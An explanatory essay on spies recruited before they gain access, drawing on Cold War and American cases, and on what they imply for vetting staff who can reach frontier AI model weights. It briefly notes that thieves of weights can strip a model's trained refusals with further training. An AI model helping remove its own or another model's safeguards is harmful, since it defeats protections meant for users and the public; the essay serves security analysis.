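# Spies recruited before they have access, and what they mean for vetting staff who can reach frontier AI model weights

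## Model weights and the three ways a spy comes to be inside

Intelligence services get many of their secrets from people who work inside the organisations that hold them. Some of those people turn to spying years into an ordinary career. Services recruit others as students or job seekers, before they know anything worth stealing, and these recruits then look for a post that will give them access. Kim Philby is the standard example. Soviet intelligence recruited him in 1934, a year after he left Cambridge, and he joined Britain's foreign intelligence service in 1940. People recruited this way are usually called moles, though "planted agent" is more exact. The time to access is the interval between an agent's recruitment and first real sight of what the service wants, which for Philby was six years.

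Governments have long tried to catch such spies through entry vetting, the checks an employer makes before hiring someone or giving them access. More recently, they have added continuous vetting, which automatically repeats checks on people who already have access. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable AI systems, encountered the problem much later. As private employers, they lack a government's investigative powers, and they hold model weights that a foreign state has good reason to want.

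### What a copy of the weights is worth

A large language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. To run the model, a computer converts text into numbers and combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition to calculate a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The developer sets the weights by training the model, which means running it over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve its predictions. The program that runs the model is short compared with the weights and contains nothing the model has learned, so anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer.

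Producing model weights costs far more than using them. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studied how to protect weights, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, excluding staff and research. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words. At that rate, GPT-4's training budget would buy about 12 trillion words of output. Newer models have long since overtaken both, but the difference in cost makes theft attractive because a thief avoids the training bill and pays only to run the model. A thief also needs the architecture, the plan of how the layers fit together, which RAND considers harder to keep secret than the weights and partly recoverable from them.

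A developer also loses control of a stolen copy. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, made this point in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024). A developer can monitor what customers ask of a model over the internet and can train the model to refuse dangerous requests. But a thief runs the copy on separate machines, where nobody is monitoring, and can remove the trained refusals with some further training. The developer also cannot recall the copy. In 2024, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked irreversibly. The incidents it cites involved a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

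Nevo argued that how long a stolen model stays useful depends on what the thief wants. For someone who wants to do serious harm, a model good enough for the purpose stays good enough after its developer has released a better one. In a race between countries for the best model, he granted that a stolen model loses some of its value as it goes out of date, though he thought a theft might still give an attacker years of advantage. That estimate dates from 2024 and can only hold for a thief who is years behind, since a rival that trails by a few months gains only a few months.

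Training methods and architecture are also worth stealing. An engineer can memorize them, and many more employees need to know them than need to read the weights. RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to defend. They run to terabytes, so they are harder to move unnoticed, and most staff who use a model don't need to read the file. Restricting file access and watching for large transfers do little to protect information that staff can learn in a meeting.

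### Why an insider is a different problem

Exfiltration means copying protected data out of the systems where it is meant to stay. Companies use firewalls, passwords and encryption to keep out people who do not have permission. An insider is anyone with authorised access, whether an employee, a contractor or a supplier's staff, and can log in with their own password and have the system decrypt the files for them. The company cannot just keep the weights offline, because its customers expect the model to be available online at all hours.

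Nevo illustrated the difficulty with a hypothetical chief executive who has 50 employees and is 98 per cent confident of each that they would never steal the weights, whatever bribe, threat or cause came their way. If all 50 can read the weights, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent, so the chance of a leak is about 64 per cent. The 98 per cent figure is an assumption for illustration, and the calculation assumes that each person decides independently. To reduce the chance of a leak to 5 per cent with all 50, the executive would need to be right about each of them 99.9 per cent of the time, which is more than anyone can claim to know about a colleague. If only five people could read the weights, the chance of a leak would fall to about 10 per cent, even at the original 98 per cent confidence.

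RAND sets out five security levels for protecting model weights, each defined by the attackers it should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 opportunistic professional hackers, and SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders such as a disgruntled employee. SL4 should stop routine operations by the leading state hacking organisations, and SL5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The levels are based on interviews with 32 experts, two of them specialists in insider threats, so they reflect informed judgement rather than test results. A planted agent does not fit neatly into one level. The agent is an insider, which suggests SL3, but is backed by a state's money, training and patience, which suggests SL4 or SL5. A later draft standard for SL5 accordingly sets tiers of staff vetting as well as technical controls.

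### Volunteer, recruited in place, planted

Insiders come to work for a foreign intelligence service in three ways. A volunteer offers secrets on their own initiative. A person recruited in place already has access when the service approaches them. A planted agent agrees to work for the service first and gets access afterwards. Planted agents are a small minority of the known American cases, though some did great damage.

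Ines, a hypothetical engineer, joins an AI company at 29 to work on the systems that run its models. Three years later she copies the weights of the newest one, and a foreign service has them by the end of the week. The company's loss is the same however she became a spy, but what anyone could have found out on the day it hired her depends on how she became one.

If Ines is a volunteer, she was an honest employee for her first two years. Then she lost a promotion, ran into debt, or came to think that no single company should own such a model, and she contacted the service herself. Even an investigator who knew everything about her at 29 would not have found a spy, because she had not yet become one. At most, the investigator would have found circumstances that many honest applicants share, such as a loan or a habit of falling out with managers.

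If the service recruited Ines in place, it probably noticed her because of her job. Someone she met at a conference may have paid her well for a harmless report on the industry and later asked for something more sensitive, or someone may have mentioned her parents, who still live within that government's reach. Again, she was not yet a spy when she was hired, so the hiring check could only have found vulnerabilities that a stranger might later exploit. From the first approach onwards, however, there may be signs to notice, such as a new contact or money without a clear source. Ines also has a chance to report the approach to her employer, if she believes she won't lose her job for doing so.

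Saudi officials cultivated two employees of Twitter while they were already working there. *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*, a Department of Justice announcement, reports charges against both employees and a third man over private account information that had gone to Saudi representatives. The department's case page, *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, records that one of the employees was found guilty of acting as an agent of a foreign government, money laundering and other counts, and acquitted on five counts of wire fraud.

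Now suppose that an officer recruited Ines at university, when she was 22, and that the service helped with her fees and encouraged her towards machine learning. Her time to access is seven years. By the day she is hired, somebody has met her, paid her and told her what to apply for, so she has to lie if the company asks whether she has any relationship with a foreign government. This is the only version in which a perfect check at hiring would catch a spy. But Ines has known for years what she has to hide, and a professional organisation is helping her prepare for the check. The volunteer passes because there is nothing to find, and the planted agent passes if she and the service have hidden the relationship well enough, so a clean result can't distinguish between them.

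A planted agent is someone who knowingly agreed to work for an intelligence service before getting access. Having a degree paid for by one's government or family abroad does not make an applicant a planted agent, and a company that treats such facts as proof will mostly turn away honest people. Someone who takes a job with a private plan to steal and then sell is a volunteer, not a planted agent, though one who formed the plan unusually early. This person is already hiding something on the day of hiring, but no service has recruited them and there may be no contact for a check to find.

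However Ines came to be a spy, once hired she still has to reach the weights and get them out, and a control on copying applies regardless of her history. If she was already working for an intelligence service when she applied, vetting before hiring and safeguards on the weights afterwards give two separate chances to stop the theft, though both may be weaker than they look.

### The public record at AI companies

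As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly identified a planted agent at a frontier AI company, but this is only limited reassurance. A company that finds one has commercial reasons to keep quiet, and a government may prefer to watch the person for a while. A planted agent who is still waiting for access has not yet stolen anything that would expose them.

The nearest thing to a known case is at OpenAI, and it does not establish that a spy was planted there. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), company personnel found an encrypted recorder on about 30 September 2026, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Somebody had put it there about two days earlier. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since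 July 2025 and was not authorized to use the room. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. They have not charged him with espionage, and no court has tried the case.

ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) describes a detention memo in which prosecutors alleged that Alfozan exchanged frequent messages with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026, and that a Saudi military official paid for his family's flight out of the country after his arrest. The messages could have begun before he joined OpenAI, as one would expect with a planted agent, but their reported content fits that explanation less well. The royal was trying to hire him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia and kept asking when he would leave OpenAI. He answered that he would stay until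 his stock vested. A service that had planted an engineer at OpenAI would ordinarily want him to remain there.

The espionage theory has since weakened in court. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work as a foreign agent. Prosecutors replied that nobody should presume their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which cites CNBC's reporting. OpenAI said after the arrest that it had no indication Alfozan had improperly accessed or exfiltrated model weights.

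Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). The filing also lists the risk that state-backed actors or competitors will pressure staff after they join, which is recruitment in place. The quoted words don't link the false applications to any particular government, and whether an applicant uses a false identity is poor evidence of whether they were planted. Someone may invent a name just to collect a salary, and a planted agent can apply under a real name, with a real degree and references from people who know nothing about the arrangement.

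## How Soviet and East German services recruited early and waited

Most of what outsiders know about planted agents comes from cases run by two services. In the 1930s Soviet intelligence recruited a group of Cambridge graduates, the Cambridge Five, who later passed it British government secrets. From the 1950s the Hauptverwaltung A (HVA), the foreign intelligence arm of East Germany's Stasi, recruited sources in West Germany in much the same way, including some students. An officer picked a young person with prospects, won them over, had them hide any politics that might bar them from government work, and steered them towards a useful career. The service then waited, usually for years, until the recruit had access to secrets.

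Outsiders have since obtained secrets of both services. In January 2025 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, released more than 100 files, which Dunton describes in *Confessions from the Cambridge Five*. They include interrogations of Kim Philby, Anthony Blunt and John Cairncross. The HVA destroyed most of its archive as East Germany collapsed, but the CIA obtained copies of its card indexes, and a database of the reports the HVA had received also survived.

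### Finding a student and winning them over

Arnold Deutsch, an Austrian-born chemist working for Soviet intelligence in London, recruited Philby in 1934. Deutsch wanted able graduates of the leading universities who sympathised with communism and whose background would help them get government posts. Philby had gone from Cambridge to Vienna, where the Communist Party had just gone underground, and in 1934 he married Litzi Friedmann, an Austrian communist who had been jailed for several weeks for her party membership. Edith Tudor-Hart, a photographer from Vienna who was already working for the Soviets in Britain, recommended the couple. Deutsch therefore had good evidence of Philby's convictions before approaching him.

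Philby suggested friends from Cambridge, including Donald Maclean and Guy Burgess, and later recruits suggested others. This spared Deutsch from approaching strangers, but it also meant that one man could lead investigators to the next. Dunton considers the phrase "spy ring" misleading because the five took separate paths and worked largely independently. Still, when two of them fled in 1951, their ties to Philby brought him under suspicion.

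The HVA found Rainer Rupp in the West German student movement. Müller-Enbergs's study of East German military espionage, *Die HV A und ihre Militärspionage* (2021), recounts that Rupp was studying economics at Mainz and hoped to become a development aid worker when a recruiter noticed him. He agreed to help in East Berlin in 1969. He was supposedly working for a documentation centre that researched Nazis and war criminals, but he soon learned that the HVA was behind it. Officers from a regional Stasi office recruited another future NATO source, the language assistant Margarete Lubig, by posing as Danish, so she too first agreed to something easier to accept than spying for East Germany.

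Gabriele Gast was a less likely recruit. She came from a conservative Catholic family, belonged to the Christian Democratic Union (CDU), and in 1968 was a doctoral student at Aachen, writing about the political role of women in East Germany. The local Stasi office had prepared for her research trip there that summer. Her official escort introduced her to a Stasi agent who called himself Karl-Heinz Schmidt and posed as a car mechanic. His job was to seduce women who might become sources, and she fell in love with him.

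Schmidt and a superior later told Gast who employed them. They said their bosses suspected her of spying for West Germany, but she could go on seeing Schmidt if she showed some willingness to help. They asked for the names of a few students and some gossip about her professors. Gast thought this fairly harmless because a student had no secrets to betray, which she could hardly have told herself as a civil servant. By the time the HVA wanted state secrets from her, she had years of contact with it to hide.

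The HVA sent Günter Guillaume, an East German who already worked for it, to West Germany in 1956 with his wife Christel. Great numbers of people were leaving the East at the time, so emigration was a good explanation for the couple's lack of a past in the West. But without a West German education or career to help him into government, Guillaume took far longer than the students to reach anything secret.

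### Hiding the politics and choosing the career

Deutsch told Philby to break with his communist friends. Philby joined a society that promoted friendship with Nazi Germany, became a journalist, and reported the Spanish Civil War for *The Times* from General Franco's side. An ordinary request for references had earlier delayed his entry into government, because he dropped a plan to join the civil service after his Cambridge referees hesitated over his politics.

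When MI6, the foreign intelligence service, hired Philby in 1940, it checked very little. A search of MI5's records found nothing against him, and a senior officer who knew his family vouched for him. Yet he was still legally married to Friedmann, whom the Austrian authorities had imprisoned as a communist seven years earlier. He had changed his friends and his newspaper, but the marriage was still on record, and an investigator who asked about his wife would have had a reason to look further.

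Rupp, too, had to withdraw gradually from left-wing circles. Another HVA recruit, the journalist Peter Wolter, presented himself as a sympathiser of the right wing of West Germany's Social Democrats while belonging to East Germany's ruling party. Such a change can leave traces, because old friends remember what someone used to believe. But it is weak evidence of recruitment, because many students give up radical politics for their own reasons.

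Gast had no such past to hide. After her doctorate she took a job at a right-wing research institute in Munich, where she photographed documents for the HVA, and in November 1973 she joined the Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND), West Germany's foreign intelligence service. Accounts differ on whether she answered a newspaper advertisement or the BND sought her out. Its background check did not find her connection with the HVA. In *Der BND nach Gehlen*, a history of the service after 1968, Bergien, Gieseke and Mühle (2025) suggest from anecdotal evidence that the BND had long drawn candidates from conservative circles, including people recommended by professors close to the Christian Democrats. They leave open how far that changed in the 1970s. Gast would have suited such a service, and her conservatism was real when she joined the CDU. Her tie to East Germany was a love affair, so communist sympathies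 would have been the wrong thing to check for.

The HVA did not always know where a career would lead. It first had the European Economic Community in mind for Rupp, so he continued his studies in Brussels as a visiting student and later took a research post at an economics institute there. He did not apply to NATO, which had its headquarters in the same city, until 1976. He passed the security check and started in January 1977. Guillaume joined the Social Democrats in Frankfurt and worked his way up as a local party official. When his party won the chancellorship in 1969, an ambitious organiser like him could hope for a job in Bonn.

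Recruits could also serve as a reserve. Zwie-Gespräch (1994), a German journal on the Stasi's past, describes a woman in the chancellor's office who wanted to stop spying and handed in her notice. She offered the Stasi her sister as a replacement. The Stasi had recruited the sister in 1960, and she applied for the vacant post on its orders.

### The wait

In the table, "entered" is the year of the agent's first job in the target institution, and "real access" is the year the agent first reached the kind of material the service wanted. The table gives only years, so each time to access could be off by several months. Ursel Lorenzen, a secretary from Hamburg, is less well known than the others, but her route into NATO was similar.

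| Agent and target | Recruited | Entered | Real access | Exposed | Time to access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim Philby, MI6 | 1934 | 1940 | 1940 | 1963 | 6 years |
| Günter Guillaume, chancellor's office | by 1956 | 1970 | 1972 | 1974 | at least 16 years |
| Ursel Lorenzen, NATO | 1961 | 1967 | about 1968 | 1979 (withdrawn) | about 7 years |
| Gabriele Gast, BND | 1968 | 1973 | by 1974 | 1990 | 5 to 6 years |
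| Rainer Rupp, NATO | 1969 | 1977 | 1977 | 1993 | 8 years |

Apart from Guillaume, these agents waited five to eight years, roughly the time it takes to finish a degree, hold a first job or two and become a credible candidate. Guillaume's figure runs from his move west, because the HVA had recruited him by then, until he became a personal assistant to Chancellor Willy Brandt. It would be 14 years if it ended on his first day in the chancellor's office. Some of the Cambridge men were quicker. The Soviets recruited Maclean in 1934, and he entered the Foreign Office the next year. Blunt joined MI5 about three years after he was recruited.

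Cairncross probably should not be counted among the planted agents. In an interview in Ohio in February 1964, he told an MI5 officer that Soviet intelligence had recruited him in 1936, soon after he joined the Foreign Office. If he was right about the order of events, the Soviets recruited him in place. Like the other four, he had studied at Cambridge and held communist sympathies, but counting all five as planted because of their university years overstates the case for early recruitment.

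The HVA was getting NATO material from Rupp's household well before his eight-year wait for a job there ended. In 1970 he met Ann-Christine Brown, a British woman, in Brussels, and they married in 1972. From September 1971 she was a secretary at a NATO communications agency. Rupp at first drew information from her, and before long she was working for the HVA too. The HVA therefore waited closer to two years than eight for NATO material. She later moved to NATO's own security office, where she was cleared to handle some of its most secret nuclear papers. When NATO checked Rupp in 1976, it already trusted his wife with secrets, which may have made him look safer.

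The HVA's network inside West German institutions as a whole peaked in the 1970s, when people it had been preparing since the 1950s and 1960s got into important posts. Waiting that long suits long careers in one field, but staff at AI companies often change jobs much sooner.

### What the access was worth

Some agents collected for a long time once they had access. Müller-Enbergs counts 1,064 items from Rupp, most of them documents. They included NATO's yearly study of what it knew about Warsaw Pact forces, from which the Soviets learned both how strong NATO thought those forces were and how much it had found out about them. Rupp also took turns on duty in NATO's situation centre, where member states' intelligence arrived. Gast began working on the BND's analysis of the Soviet Union within a year of her arrival and was deputy head of the section by 1986. She prepared reports for the chancellor's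 office and passed copies of such work to East Berlin.

Philby's access also protected him. Defectors were among the greatest dangers to a planted agent, and he was well placed to hear of them first. In 1945 Konstantin Volkov, a Soviet intelligence officer in Turkey, privately offered to defect to Britain. According to ABC News' *Queen Elizabeth II wasn't told about Soviet spy in her palace*, he would have brought details of Soviet moles with him. Philby, by then a senior MI6 officer working against the Soviets, warned Moscow. Soviet agents took Volkov and his wife back to Moscow, where they were executed. Philby admitted his part in this to an MI6 officer in 1963.

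Even good intelligence might not be used well. The HVA's reports for East German leaders went through the Stasi's central evaluation staff and then the minister, Erich Mielke, who decided what to pass on. Müller-Enbergs infers that the reports reflected what the recipient expected to read as well as what the sources had found. He is also cautious about the best-known claim for Rupp, that his reports calmed Soviet fears of a nuclear attack during a NATO exercise in November 1983. Rupp did report that NATO was planning no attack, but researchers have so far found no sign in Politburo minutes that the Soviet leadership discussed such a danger.

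After gaining access, these agents supplied documents for many years. Someone who can copy model weights might need access only once, so an employer could have only a few days, rather than years, to notice something.

### How investigators found them

Investigators came to suspect Philby through his friends. American codebreakers studying wartime Soviet telegrams had narrowed the search for a spy to Maclean, who fled to the Soviet Union with Burgess in May 1951. MI6 called Philby home from Washington, and he tried to blame Burgess for tipping Maclean off. In December the barrister Helenus Milmo questioned him for MI5. Dunton reports that in the 89-page transcript Philby often had no answer, but he did not confess. He lost his post but later worked for MI6 again while a newspaper correspondent in Beirut.

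MI5 got proof against Philby in 1962, when Flora Solomon, an old friend of his, said he had tried to recruit her before the war. Nicholas Elliott, an MI6 officer and another friend, confronted him in Beirut in January 1963 and got a partial confession covering the years up to 1940. Philby said he had stopped spying in 1946 but gave no convincing reason, so the confession is better evidence of how he began than of when he stopped. He fled to Moscow the same month, more than eleven years after MI5 began to suspect him.

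The prospect of vetting helped to expose Blunt. In 1963 Michael Straight, an American whom Blunt had recruited at Cambridge, was in line for a federal arts post. He expected the FBI to examine his past, so he told the authorities his story first. In April 1964 the MI5 officer Arthur Martin promised Blunt that nobody would act against him if he told the truth. Blunt confessed, though Martin thought he was still holding something back. The public did not find out until 1979, when Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher named Blunt in Parliament (The Moscow Times, 2025).

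Guillaume is the clearest example of a check that found evidence against a spy and still failed. When the chancellor's office considered hiring him, officials found reports from the 1950s that linked him to East German intelligence work. They questioned him about the reports, he denied everything, and they hired him. An officer finally identified him in 1973, also from old evidence. West German counterintelligence had decrypted HVA radio messages in the 1950s that contained family greetings to an unnamed agent, and the officer noticed that the dates matched birthdays in the Guillaume family. The authorities left him close to Brandt for almost a year while they gathered evidence. They arrested him in April 1974, and Brandt resigned in May.

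Nobody caught Gast while the HVA still existed. After the Berlin Wall fell, Karl-Christoph Großmann, a former HVA colonel, told West German intelligence what he knew about the HVA's sources. In September 1990 police arrested Gast at the Austrian border on her way to meet Schmidt. She had worked at the BND for almost 17 years. Investigators had only a code name for Rupp, Topas, from an HVA analyst who had changed sides. In 1993 the CIA shared its copies of the HVA card indexes with Germany. The indexes matched code names to real names, and police arrested Rupp that summer.

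Entry vetting therefore stopped none of the five people in the table. NATO and the BND each carried out a check that found nothing disqualifying, MI6 barely checked, and the chancellor's office had a warning but explained it away. The five were exposed outside the hiring process, through defectors, old messages, captured records and an acquaintance's recollection.

### What the method cost, and the cases nobody sees

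Early recruitment also had drawbacks for the services. Stalin's purges in the late 1930s killed several of the officers who had run the Cambridge spies. Moscow also closed its London station for much of 1940, the year Philby joined MI6, and lost contact with agents it had spent six years preparing. When their material began to arrive in large amounts, some officers in Moscow thought it was too good to be true. By 1943 they suspected that the Cambridge men were working for the British and sent a team to London to follow them. Yuri Modin, who handled the group from 1948, said long afterwards that even the KGB had never really understood Philby.

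The suspicion was understandable. A service that recruits someone at 22 sees them only occasionally over the following years, while they live among its enemies and learn to deceive everyone they know. It cannot easily tell whether they have changed their minds.

An agent's life could also change during the wait or after it. Around 1980 Gast took in her sister's disabled child and wanted to give up spying. The HVA told her that quitting would also end her meetings with Schmidt, and she carried on. Markus Wolf, who headed the HVA for most of its existence, met her seven times, apparently in part to keep her willing, but few sources could have received so much attention.

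Other recruits never reached the intended target. An expert in protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, code-named Frank, offered himself to the HVA in 1969, and it hoped to place him at NATO. Müller-Enbergs records that it never did, although he delivered 163 documents, including research papers from a West German military institute. A section meant to spy on NATO commands got its best results from a woman who reported on the CDU. Straight, the American from Cambridge, followed Soviet advice to return home, worked for a time in the State Department and, by his own account, handed over nothing important.

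Figures for 1988 suggest that only a minority of HVA agents had reached a target. The HVA then had 1,553 agents with West German citizenship, of whom 449, or about 29 per cent, supplied information from inside an institution it was trying to penetrate. In the department responsible for NATO and the European Economic Community, 12 of 72 agents and contacts did so, or about 17 per cent. Some of the others had supporting jobs or passed on useful knowledge from elsewhere. The HVA had recruited some of the insiders when they already worked there. The share of early recruits who gained access to secrets could therefore be higher or lower than either percentage.

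The HVA sometimes withdrew productive agents to keep them from being caught. In January 1979 Werner Stiller, one of its officers, defected to West Germany. *Der Spiegel* also published a photograph of Wolf taken on a trip to Stockholm, where another HVA general had met Dieter Will, Lorenzen's partner and fellow agent. The leadership ordered Lorenzen and Will home in March, over strong objections from the department that ran them. The HVA had graded 33 of her reports "very valuable", and she had been able to copy papers on how NATO would decide to use nuclear weapons. Rupp did not have access to those papers, and the HVA never replaced that part of her work.

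The most famous cases are weak evidence of how often the method works. Müller-Enbergs warns against judging the whole HVA by Rupp. Bergien and his co-editors note that historians have begun to revise the popular picture of an almost unbeatable Eastern lead in long-term agents, and point to periods when West German counterintelligence found spies by searching large sets of personal data for suspicious patterns. That work deserves some weight against the failures in the table, because it suggests that systematic checks on people already living and working in the country could catch agents whom a hiring interview had missed.

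The surviving records also overrepresent successes. In the 1990s, German prosecutors could try only spies who had still been active in the late 1980s, because the statute of limitations had expired for the others. The HVA's database begins in 1969 and lists the information the service received. A student who signed up in 1965, failed to get a government job and stopped answering messages would appear in neither the trial records nor the database.

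## Planted applicants who faced American vetting

Ana Montes, Kendall Myers and Glenn Shriver each agreed to work for a foreign intelligence service and then applied for American government jobs that would give them access to secrets. Montes and Myers got the jobs and spied for Cuba for many years. Shriver took money from Chinese intelligence officers, but the FBI arrested him before he had access to any secrets.

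Montes's vetting is by far the best documented of the three. After her conviction, a committee of the House of Representatives asked for an inquiry, and the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General produced its *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005). The inspectors collected more than 250,000 pages of records and interviewed Montes and 78 current and former officials. Censors blacked out much of the published version, including most of the passages on her polygraph and how the hunt for her began.

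### How the three came to apply

In the summer of 1984 Montes was a paralegal at the Department of Justice and had just finished her classes for a master's degree at Johns Hopkins University. She told fellow students she was angry about American support for the Contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. One of the students was working for Cuban intelligence and asked whether she would meet some friends who needed news articles about Nicaragua translated. In December she had dinner in New York with a Cuban intelligence official and agreed to help. She made a secret trip to Cuba in March 1985 and in June applied to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. She started as an analyst on 30 September.

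It is unclear whether Cuba chose the DIA for Montes. After her arrest she insisted that she had picked it herself, but during plea negotiations in 2002 her lawyer said the Cubans had steered her towards the agency and helped with the application. Either way, she was a planted agent, since she had agreed to work for Cuba before she applied. But she already had some access. She had been eligible for Top Secret information since 1980 and saw classified papers at the Department of Justice when her work required it, though she thought them too old and too narrow to be much help to Nicaragua.

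She waited about nine months for access, compared with five to eight years for most of the Soviet and East German agents, because she had already finished her studies and had a government job. Myers's wait was more like theirs. Cuban intelligence began to recruit him in 1978 and told him to look for a post with access to secrets. The State Department cleared him in 1985, and he then worked there as an intelligence analyst.

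Shriver, who grew up in Michigan, had learned Mandarin as an exchange student and moved back to Shanghai in October 2004, aged 22. Washingtonian's *Mole-in-Training* recounts that he answered an advertisement for an essay on American relations with China and received $120 from a woman who called herself Amanda. A few months later she introduced him to two men, and he soon realised that all three were Chinese intelligence officers. They offered him friendship and asked whether he had thought of working for the State Department or the CIA. He took the entrance exam for the American diplomatic service in April 2005 and April 2006. He failed both times, but the officers paid him $10,000 for the first attempt and $20,000 for the second. In June 2007 he applied to the part of the CIA that runs spies abroad, and in September he flew to Shanghai and collected another $40,000.

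Washingtonian describes this as the first time China had recruited an American citizen and tried to plant him inside the CIA, though it may only have been the first such attempt to reach a court. China Brief's *Shriver Case Highlights Traditional Chinese Espionage*, published a month after his guilty plea, quotes a former head of FBI counterintelligence who said in 1997 that the bureau had seen people encouraged to apply to the CIA, the FBI and defence agencies. It also cites Chi Mak, an engineer who, according to the FBI, had worked under Chinese direction since he left China in the 1960s. He reached the United States in 1978 and got a security clearance in 1996.

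### What the application forms did

When an applicant lies on a form, investigators have a written claim they can test. Shriver denied on the CIA's questionnaire that he had had any contact with a foreign government in the previous seven years. According to the Department of Justice's *Michigan Man Sentenced 48 Months for Attempting to Spy*, he had met one or more of the Chinese officers about 20 times since 2004. He also left out his 2007 trip to China, and he lied again in a series of screening interviews.

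Prosecutors first indicted Shriver for those answers, as false statements to the CIA. He had never held a secret, so he could not have passed one on, and espionage is hard to prove without a confession or an agent caught in the act. By the time of that indictment, he had told an FBI agent in detail about his dealings with the Chinese, and prosecutors later charged him with conspiring to pass on defence information. He pleaded guilty in October 2010, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

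Shriver had never reached a State Department security check because he could not pass the department's exam. A planted agent has to win the job as well as hide their ties to the intelligence service, and a service that recruits a student cannot be sure the student will manage either.

Montes's papers for the DIA contained two lies that had nothing to do with Cuba. She said Johns Hopkins had awarded her degree in June 1984, though she had only completed the courses. She also said she had used a drug once in 1979, when she had done so in 1982 as a federal employee. Investigators uncovered the first lie within a year of her application, and she admitted the second in 1991.

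### Sixteen years of checks on Montes

The DIA and other agencies looked at Montes repeatedly. In the table, SCI stands for Sensitive Compartmented Information, intelligence that even people with a Top Secret clearance need separate approval to see.

| When | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | FBI investigation for her Department of Justice job | Entirely favourable; eligible for Top Secret and SCI |
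| August 1985 | DIA interview and review of the FBI's findings | No objection; hired with an interim clearance |
| June 1986 | Full background investigation | False degree and other concerns; no formal action |
| 1986 to 1988 | Yearly statements by her supervisor | No security problems |
| 1991 | Five-year reinvestigation | Doubts about her honesty; access renewed |
| By 1994 | Polygraph | Passed |
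| 1996 | Report by a co-worker | DIA inquiry could not substantiate it |
| 1996 to 1997 | Second reinvestigation | No concerns; access renewed |
| 2000 to 2001 | Match with an unidentified Cuban agent | FBI investigation and arrest |

In 1985 the DIA was growing fast and needed more people to work on the wars in Central America, so it let Montes start before it had finished checking her. Its security staff relied at first on the FBI's five-year-old investigation and their own interview, and began a full background investigation two days after she arrived. Early in 1986 her office asked for her to get SCI access quickly because it had too few analysts to support American policy in El Salvador. Security staff granted a waiver, and she had access from 5 February, four months before the investigation ended. Such waivers were not automatic, but they were not unusual for new employees.

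The investigators reported in June. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General lists the false degree and her trustworthiness among several security concerns. One official had also suggested that she was disloyal because she opposed American policy on Nicaragua. When an investigator asked her about this, she said she was loyal and had a constitutional right to criticise her government. She had plainly lied to her employer about her degree, but her politics were poor evidence of espionage. She did have a right to criticise the government, and most of her fellow students and professors at Johns Hopkins shared her opinion of the Contras.

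In July a DIA security official wanted a written referral that could have led to Montes's dismissal. She was still on probation, so the agency could have removed her more easily than an established employee. Instead, officials exchanged informal notes and could not agree on whether falsely claiming a degree was a security matter or a personnel matter. A supervisor who raised the case with another office was advised against it. Nobody took formal action, and the security staff approved her for permanent SCI access.

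She had then been spying for less than two years. The officials had no sign of a link to Cuba and saw her as a promising analyst who had done the coursework and exaggerated the result. Even so, they had found evidence that she would deceive them to get the job, and the agency had no settled way to decide how to respond.

The lie about drugs came out in 1991. Montes told investigators that she had feared the DIA would not hire her and had not understood how seriously it took honesty. The reviewer noted her tendency to "twist the truth" and called her honesty some cause for concern. But the deception was six years old, and the reviewer thought the interviews would impress on her how serious it had been. The DIA renewed her access. Five colleagues and supervisors had spoken well of her, and Johns Hopkins confirmed that it had awarded her degree in 1988, after she paid a debt to the university.

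A reinvestigation was also a weaker check than the investigation she had faced as a new employee, because it covered only the years since the previous investigation and required fewer inquiries. Investigators who looked at her finances had little to find, because she spied out of conviction and said she would have refused a salary from Cuba. The Inspector General found no credible evidence that she received anything close to the $2.5 million that Moscow paid Aldrich Ames of the CIA for secrets, or the more than $600,000 it paid Robert Hanssen of the FBI.

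### The polygraph

A polygraph records physical reactions such as breathing and pulse while an examiner asks questions. The CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, tested applicants with it in 1985, but the DIA was only then setting up a polygraph unit. When Montes applied, she knew she would not have to take a polygraph test.

Montes did take a polygraph later. The date is blacked out, but the Inspector General places it in the years up to 1994. DIA examiners could ask only about counterintelligence, including whether an employee had ever engaged in espionage or had unauthorised contact with a foreign government. Montes passed, although she had been meeting Cuban officers every two or three weeks. The DIA destroyed polygraph charts after about 90 days, so nobody could check hers after her arrest for what the examiner had missed. The inspectors recommended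 that defence agencies keep such charts for at least 35 years.

She was due for another test in 2001 because the National Intelligence Council, which prepares assessments for the president and senior officials, had offered her a fellowship that required one. By then the FBI was investigating her. In February the DIA's director froze all outside assignments, and she never took the test.

One passed test doesn't show how often polygraphs miss liars. A test may also keep people from applying. The Inspector General cites a study of four other American spies, including Jonathan Pollard. All four feared that a counterintelligence polygraph would expose them, and none would have applied for a job that required one. Montes's choice of an agency with no such test is consistent with that, although she had several other reasons to want the DIA.

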